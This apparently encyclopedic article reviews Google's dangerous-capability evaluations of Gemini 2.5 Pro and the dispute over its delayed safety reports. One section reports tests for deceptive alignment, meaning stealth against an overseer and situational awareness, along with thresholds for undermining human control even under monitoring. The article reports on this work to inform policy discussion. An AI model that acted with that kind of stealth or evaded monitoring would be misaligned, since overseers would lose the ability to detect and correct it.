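| Cybersecurity | Autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organizations |
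| Cybersecurity | Uplift 1 | Help attackers cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more |
| Machine learning research | Autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI research at a competitive cost |
| Machine learning research | Uplift 1 | Substantially accelerate AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate |
| Deceptive alignment | Instrumental Reasoning 1 | Have enough stealth and awareness of its situation that it might undermine human control |
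| Deceptive alignment | Instrumental Reasoning 2 | Do the same even when people monitor its relevant outputs, including its reasoning |

Google also sets an alert threshold, a test result well below the critical level, to give itself time to respond. Google reasons that if a model stays under the threshold, models developed before the next round of tests are unlikely to reach the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the seven critical levels, but it reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1.

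### CBRN

Google based its CBRN result on expert judgement rather than a single score. Specialists assessed the model's answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and Google also ran multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry. The model scored higher than any earlier Gemini model on every multiple-choice test, and its written answers were often detailed and accurate, but the specialists concluded that it did not consistently or completely help a user past the most difficult stages.

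Google adds that Gemini 2.0 could already produce many of the same answers. This helps show how much risk 2.5 Pro added, but it is weak evidence that the total risk is low. If Google compared each model only with the last, small increases could add up without any one of them causing concern. Google also compared the answers with what a user could find by searching the web, a better baseline because it does not rise with each new model.

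Written tests cannot show how much a model helps with practical laboratory work. When Google later assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it considered preliminary results from an outside randomized trial that compared novices using language models, including 2.5 Pro, with novices using only the internet. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found no evidence, in this trial or its other tests, that Gemini 3 Pro would give novices enough help to cause additional severe harm.

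### Cybersecurity

Google's cybersecurity tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. On an older set, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 easy challenges, 11 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. This set is of little use for measuring progress, because the easy and medium challenges had become too easy and the hard ones were still too difficult.

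A newer set of challenges, the key skills benchmark, covers four abilities that attackers need: researching a target, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 7 of 8 easy challenges, 14 of 28 medium ones and 6 of 12 hard ones. Google sets the hard challenges at the level of an experienced professional.

Google gave the model 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt worked, so this result does not mean that the model succeeds half the time on professional-level tasks. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would have about a 92% chance of solving a challenge at least once in 50 attempts. This method makes sense for a safety test, because an attacker can also try repeatedly, but it is a poor measure of reliability.

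Google allowed earlier models only 10 to 30 attempts, so part of 2.5 Pro's advantage over them may come from the extra attempts. The March and May versions of 2.5 Pro each solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges. The May model card does not give the number of attempts, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 4 to 6 reflects a more capable model.

The March version had already reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1, and Google thought a revision within the next few months might reach the critical level. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the test setup, baselines and metrics among the details Google disclosed. But Google did not publish the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how far above it the model scored or how far below the critical level it was.

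### Machine learning research

To test whether the model could automate AI research, Google used RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It left out two tasks that required internet access. Each remaining task comes with a working but poor starting solution and a good solution written by an expert. Different tasks use different units, so RE-Bench converts each result *y* to a normalised score,

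(*y* − *y*ₛ) / (*y*ᵣ − *y*ₛ),

where *y*ₛ is the score of the starting solution and *y*ᵣ that of the expert's. Suppose the starting solution scores 20 and the expert's scores 60. A model that reaches 40 has made half of the expert's improvement and gets 0.5, or 50%. A model that reaches 70 gets 1.25, or 125%, although 70 is only about 17% higher than 60.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's best runs scored between 50% and 125%, and on two tasks they beat the expert's solution. One task was to build a language model without division or exponentiation, both of which transformers rely on. In one attempt, the model borrowed ideas from MLP-Mixer, a different kind of network that could work without those operations.

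Google simulated a budget of 32 hours per task, divided into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, and used the best result for most tasks. The choice of method has a large effect on the score. After Google adopted METR's method, its May model card gave the March version an average normalised score of 0.73, but another part of the card still put the model's average at roughly 10–30% of expert performance, apparently from the earlier calculation.

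Google set the alert threshold for Autonomy 1 above human performance on RE-Bench, and the model did not reach it. Google argues that AI should match people on RE-Bench's short, self-contained tasks long before it can run a whole research programme. This is reasonable, but if the argument is wrong, the alert would come late.

The evidence on Uplift 1 was weaker because Google had no dedicated test for whether the model could substantially accelerate AI research. It inferred from the Autonomy 1 result that the model probably could not. Google's detailed assessment was "likely no", but its summary table lists the level simply as not reached.

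### Deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model appears to cooperate while pursuing other goals. Google tested two abilities such a model would need: stealth, or acting without alerting an overseer, and situational awareness, or understanding and using the details of its own setup. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges. Google ran these tests on the 25 March version, not the one it made generally available in June.

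### From "not reached" to "unlikely to pose significant risk"

Google concluded from these results that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm". This follows only if the critical levels cover the main dangers and the tests reveal the model's full abilities. The repeated attempts support the second assumption, since a model that fails a challenge 50 times probably can't solve it reliably, though a user with better tools or more patience might still get further.

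The safety buffer is meant to cover some of this uncertainty, as well as the gap between tests. It relies on capabilities improving fairly smoothly, so that a model crosses the alert threshold before a successor reaches the critical level. In May, Google wrote that if a model stayed below the threshold, Google could "assume" that models developed before the next regular tests would not reach the critical level. In June, Google changed the wording to say that they were "unlikely" to reach it, which better fits the evidence.

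In its June report, Google judged that models developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach any critical level other than Cyber Uplift 1. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published about six weeks later on 1 August, reported that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN. Google at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level. Further analysis showed that it had not, so the June prediction held.

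The conclusion about 2.5 Pro still seems sound for most levels. It is weakest for AI research uplift, which Google did not test directly, and for Cyber Uplift 1, where the model had already used up the buffer. For the cyber level, Google had to rely on its judgement that a model failing half of the hard challenges could not yet make major attacks ten times cheaper. The conclusion concerns only severe harm, so it does not cover prompt injection.

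### After the cyber alert

Google responded to the alert by testing cyber capabilities more often and speeding up work on safeguards. In *Import AI 411*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described this as preparation for much more powerful systems. No model reached the critical level in the additional tests Google had run by June.

Deep Think also reached the cyber alert threshold, as did Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for 2.5 Pro. Google had by then added a second, harder set of 13 challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

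Between 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the level changed from requiring a tenfold reduction in the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks to requiring enough help with such attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest safeguards. A measure based on harm is arguably closer to what matters, and a test that a model has almost completed needs harder questions. Because the standards differ, though, the "not reached" results for the two models do not show that Gemini 3 Pro would have stayed below the original level.

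Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the cybersecurity assessment of that newer model, safeguards against misuse and a trusted-access programme.

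## When the safety documents appeared, and the dispute over the delay

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety document. It published a short model card 22 days later, its first results on dangerous capabilities after 34 days, and the full technical report after 84. Critics accused the company of breaking three sets of voluntary promises, and Google replied that it had kept them. The promises give each side some support because they call for reports on major new models but set no deadline.

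### What Google had promised

In July 2023, Google and several other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", where the scope is limited to models more powerful overall than any already released. The reports should include the company's safety evaluations, with results on dangerous capabilities where it can responsibly disclose them, and the results of adversarial testing.

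The pledge has no deadline, but the introduction to the commitments is stricter. It describes a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", including through outside testing and publication of the results.

In October 2023, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which Google agreed to follow. The code calls for transparency reports on "all new significant releases" and for testing at several stages, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". Under the code, companies should keep their reports up to date, but it sets no deadline for the first one.

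Google and 15 other companies then accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to assess a model's risks throughout its life, "including before deploying that model or system", according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They should also consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves each company much discretion.

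Two paragraphs of the Seoul text deal with openness. Paragraph VII calls for public transparency about how a company carries out the commitments, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive information. Paragraph VIII calls on the company to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing its models. A company that used no outside testers could comply with Paragraph VIII by saying so. Neither paragraph sets a deadline, and the text does not define deployment.

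The White House pledge clearly covered the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which topped Epoch AI's index when Google released it without a report. Whether the pledge covered the May and June versions is less clear, because OpenAI's o3 had overtaken Gemini by then.

### What Google published, and when

| Date in 2025 | Days after launch | Document | Safety information it added |
|---|---|---|---|
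| 25 March | 0 | None | None |
| 16 April | 22 | Model card | Five automated test results, compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| 28 April | 34 | Revised model card | Frontier Safety Framework results for the March version, including the cyber alert |
| 9 May | 45 | Model card, revised again | New cyber results for the 6 May preview |
| 17 June | 84 | Technical report | Results for the model family, including automated red teaming, prompt injection and outside testing |
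| July | – | Technical report, revised | None; the safety results stayed the same |

In the April card, Google listed Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the tests it performed but did not give their results. Readers could not tell whether the model had come close to a critical capability level, or even which domains Google had tested. Google promised further reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon".

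Google put those results into a longer version of the card instead, which TIME dates to 28 April. Clark quoted the cyber alert in a newsletter in the first week of May, so the results were public before Google revised the card again on 9 May.

The 9 May edition covered the new preview that Google had released three days earlier. Google repeated some of the cybersecurity tests on the preview and checked it for child safety. For the other dangerous capabilities, Google relied on the March version's results, which were below the alert thresholds. In this edition, Google no longer promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities.

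Google also published a report under the G7 code on 18 April, two days after the first card. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers a questionnaire about the company's general risk management, so it does not replace a report on a particular model.

Google published the technical report on the day Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available, as it had said it would. In July, it posted a revised version to arXiv, a public archive of research papers.

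Some press accounts have the dates wrong. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, an article in Fortune, places the Seoul summit in February 2024 and says that Google seemed to provide a longer report in late June, months after the full release. TIME also dates the summit to February. The summit was in May, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) first appeared on 21 May 2024. Google published the technical report with the full release on 17 June 2025. Nolan may have meant a later model card, since Google's list dates the current card for 2.5 Pro to 27 June. The article also omits the April revision, the most important document for judging the delay.

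### The critics

Within days of the launch, Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, that the release was "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". He pointed out that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all published safety documents with their models, though OpenAI had not done so for Deep Research, a tool it released in February.

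Hashim worried less about the broken promise than about outsiders being unable to tell, without a report, whether Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities at all. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. If Gemini was better than those models, as Google claimed, it might carry the same risk. Voluntary safety rules depend on outsiders being able to see whether companies follow them, and Hashim concluded that governments would have to regulate.

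Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, made a similar criticism in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). He argued that if companies could not keep even basic voluntary promises, they were releasing models too quickly.

Bankston was also dissatisfied with the first model card, calling it "meager" and part of a "race to the bottom" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Bankston offered two explanations for the missing results. Either Google had not finished testing before the release, and perhaps still had not, or it had finished but decided to withhold the results until the model was fully available. The first would be a failure of safety, and the second would be a failure of openness.

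Bankston also worried about Google's plan to publish a full report only once per model family. A single report could miss differences within the family, because a developer can train an existing model further for a special purpose, such as coding or cybersecurity, and the new version may behave very differently from the original.

The dispute resumed on 29 August, when PauseAI UK, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. The letter's page now lists 63 signatories, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

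PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, particularly paragraph VIII. It asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to name the outside testers of every model and the dates of their work.

Google published the first model card 22 days after the release, and by August it had also published the revised card and the technical report. The letter's history is incomplete because it says that only a minimal model card appeared a month after the release. Its complaint about outside testers was stronger, since journalists had asked Google in April whether the British or American government AI safety institutes had tested the model, and Google had not answered.

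Other AI companies had similar delays. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research 22 days after release, the same delay as for Google's first card. According to TIME, xAI had still not published a report on Grok 4, which it released in July, when the letter appeared. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group chose Google because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

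### Google's reply

Google's first defence was that it had tested the model before releasing it. It told Fortune on 2 April that it had completed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" and that a report was coming. After the first card appeared, it called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". In August it said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

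The April statement referred to development evaluations, which Google runs during and after training, and assurance evaluations, which staff outside the development team run. Google's model cards list the Frontier Safety Framework evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, separately from both. The statement could therefore have been true even if Google had not finished those tests.

The model cards do not make clear whether Google ran its evaluations before the March launch. The April card describes them, including those under the framework, as "held prior to release". But it calls the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", a name Google introduced on 4 April, so "release" could mean the paid preview instead of the March launch. The May card omits the words "held prior to release".

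The May card gives another reason for Google's confidence, which is that tests of Gemini 2.0 had suggested Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. This prediction follows from the framework's safety buffer and turned out to be correct, but it was based on an older model, and the critics were asking about tests of the new one. Google evidently tested the March version for everyday harms before releasing it to the public. It remains unclear whether Google had also finished the tests for severe harms by then, so Bankston's first explanation is still possible.

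### Whether an experimental release is a deployment

Google's second defence was that the March version was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, made this case to TechCrunch on 3 April, in an interview that TIME later summarized. She said that Google releases an experimental model in a limited way, collects feedback and improves the model before the production launch. She also said that Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results in a model card at that launch.

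Google seems to have followed Doshi's rule before 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and notes that Google released that model only as an experiment. Google also did slightly more than the rule required for 2.5 Pro, since it published the card and the framework results while the model was still a preview. But 2.0 Pro also shows a weakness in the rule, because a model that never leaves the experimental stage may never get a card.

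The word "limited" is harder to defend, because a few days before the interview Google had opened the March version to all free users of the Gemini app, hundreds of millions of people according to TIME. Google said it wanted to get the model to more people "asap". Developers still had low request limits, but these restricted how much each person could use the model, not who could use it.

Safety reports exist largely because of what users might do with a model. An experimental model can give someone as much help with a cyberattack as an equally capable finished one. The "experimental" label can warn customers that the model may change or disappear, but it does not reduce the risk to other people. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory of the letter, compared such a release to a carmaker selling an untested car and asking drivers to report brake failures. The comparison goes too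 far, because Google had done some testing, but Croft is right that feedback from the public should not replace tests.

The March release was therefore a deployment by any useful definition. Whether it was a deployment hardly matters under the White House commitments, because they refer to "public releases" and make no exception for experimental ones.

That still does not prove that Google broke its commitments. The Seoul text requires a company to assess risks before deployment, but none of the three texts sets a deadline for publication. Requiring every report on launch day might also lead a company to rush its evaluations or pull safety staff away from more urgent work. A deadline a few weeks after launch could avoid this.

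Google had not announced any such period, though, and a promise to publish at some unspecified time does little for people who are already using the model or exposed to its misuse. Most readers of the pledges would have expected a report at or near the release. It is probably fairest to say that Google met the literal terms on reporting, but late, and failed to serve their evident purpose for about five weeks.

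### Who tested the model outside Google

Google paid outside groups to test Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the June technical report, which does not name them. They had black-box access, meaning they could send prompts and read the answers but not inspect the model's internal workings. Google gave them the 6 May preview, not the version it made generally available in June. By 6 May, the public had been using the March version for six weeks.

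Outside testing mattered particularly for chemical weapons, because Google's own specialists had not assessed the model's open-ended answers on chemistry. The May card says that outside testers covered the subject, but it reports only Google's internal results.

In August, Google finally named some of the testers, telling TIME that they included the security company Dreadnode, Vaultis, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Google also said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had tested Gemini 2.5 but had received it only after the 25 March release.

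Google presented the institute's checks as part of its "development process". That description is fair for the May and June versions, since Google was still revising the model, but the checks cannot have influenced the decision to release the March version. The Seoul commitments probably allow this practice, because they call for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The practice fits less well with the introduction to the White House commitments, which makes outside testing part of a company's duty before it introduces a product to the public.

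The August statement, made five months after the release, partly satisfied paragraph VIII. It did not report the British institute's findings or mention its American counterpart. The second omission is notable because the Seoul text gives a special role to a company's "home government", which it defines by the location of the company's headquarters. Google's headquarters are in the United States.

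### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google was already more cautious with Deep Think. When it announced the mode in May 2025, it said it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" before a wide release, SecurityBrief US reported. Google published Deep Think's model card on 1 August. In October it published a separate card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which partly addresses Bankston's fear that specialized versions would go undocumented.

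The clearest change came with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google launched on 18 November 2025. Google's list gives the same date for the model card's latest update, so the card first appeared no later than launch day. Google also published a separate report on the model's Frontier Safety Framework results. It had promised this kind of report in April 2025 but then published a longer model card instead. On its safety page, Google DeepMind now directs readers to such reports for the full results and to the model cards for summaries.

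For Gemini 4 Argon, Google again published a model card, dated 13 October 2026, and a separate safety and security report. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, published results for another model in the family, Gemini 4 Carbon, in October 2026, but Google's list of model cards still had no card for it on 23 November. Google may have documented Carbon elsewhere.
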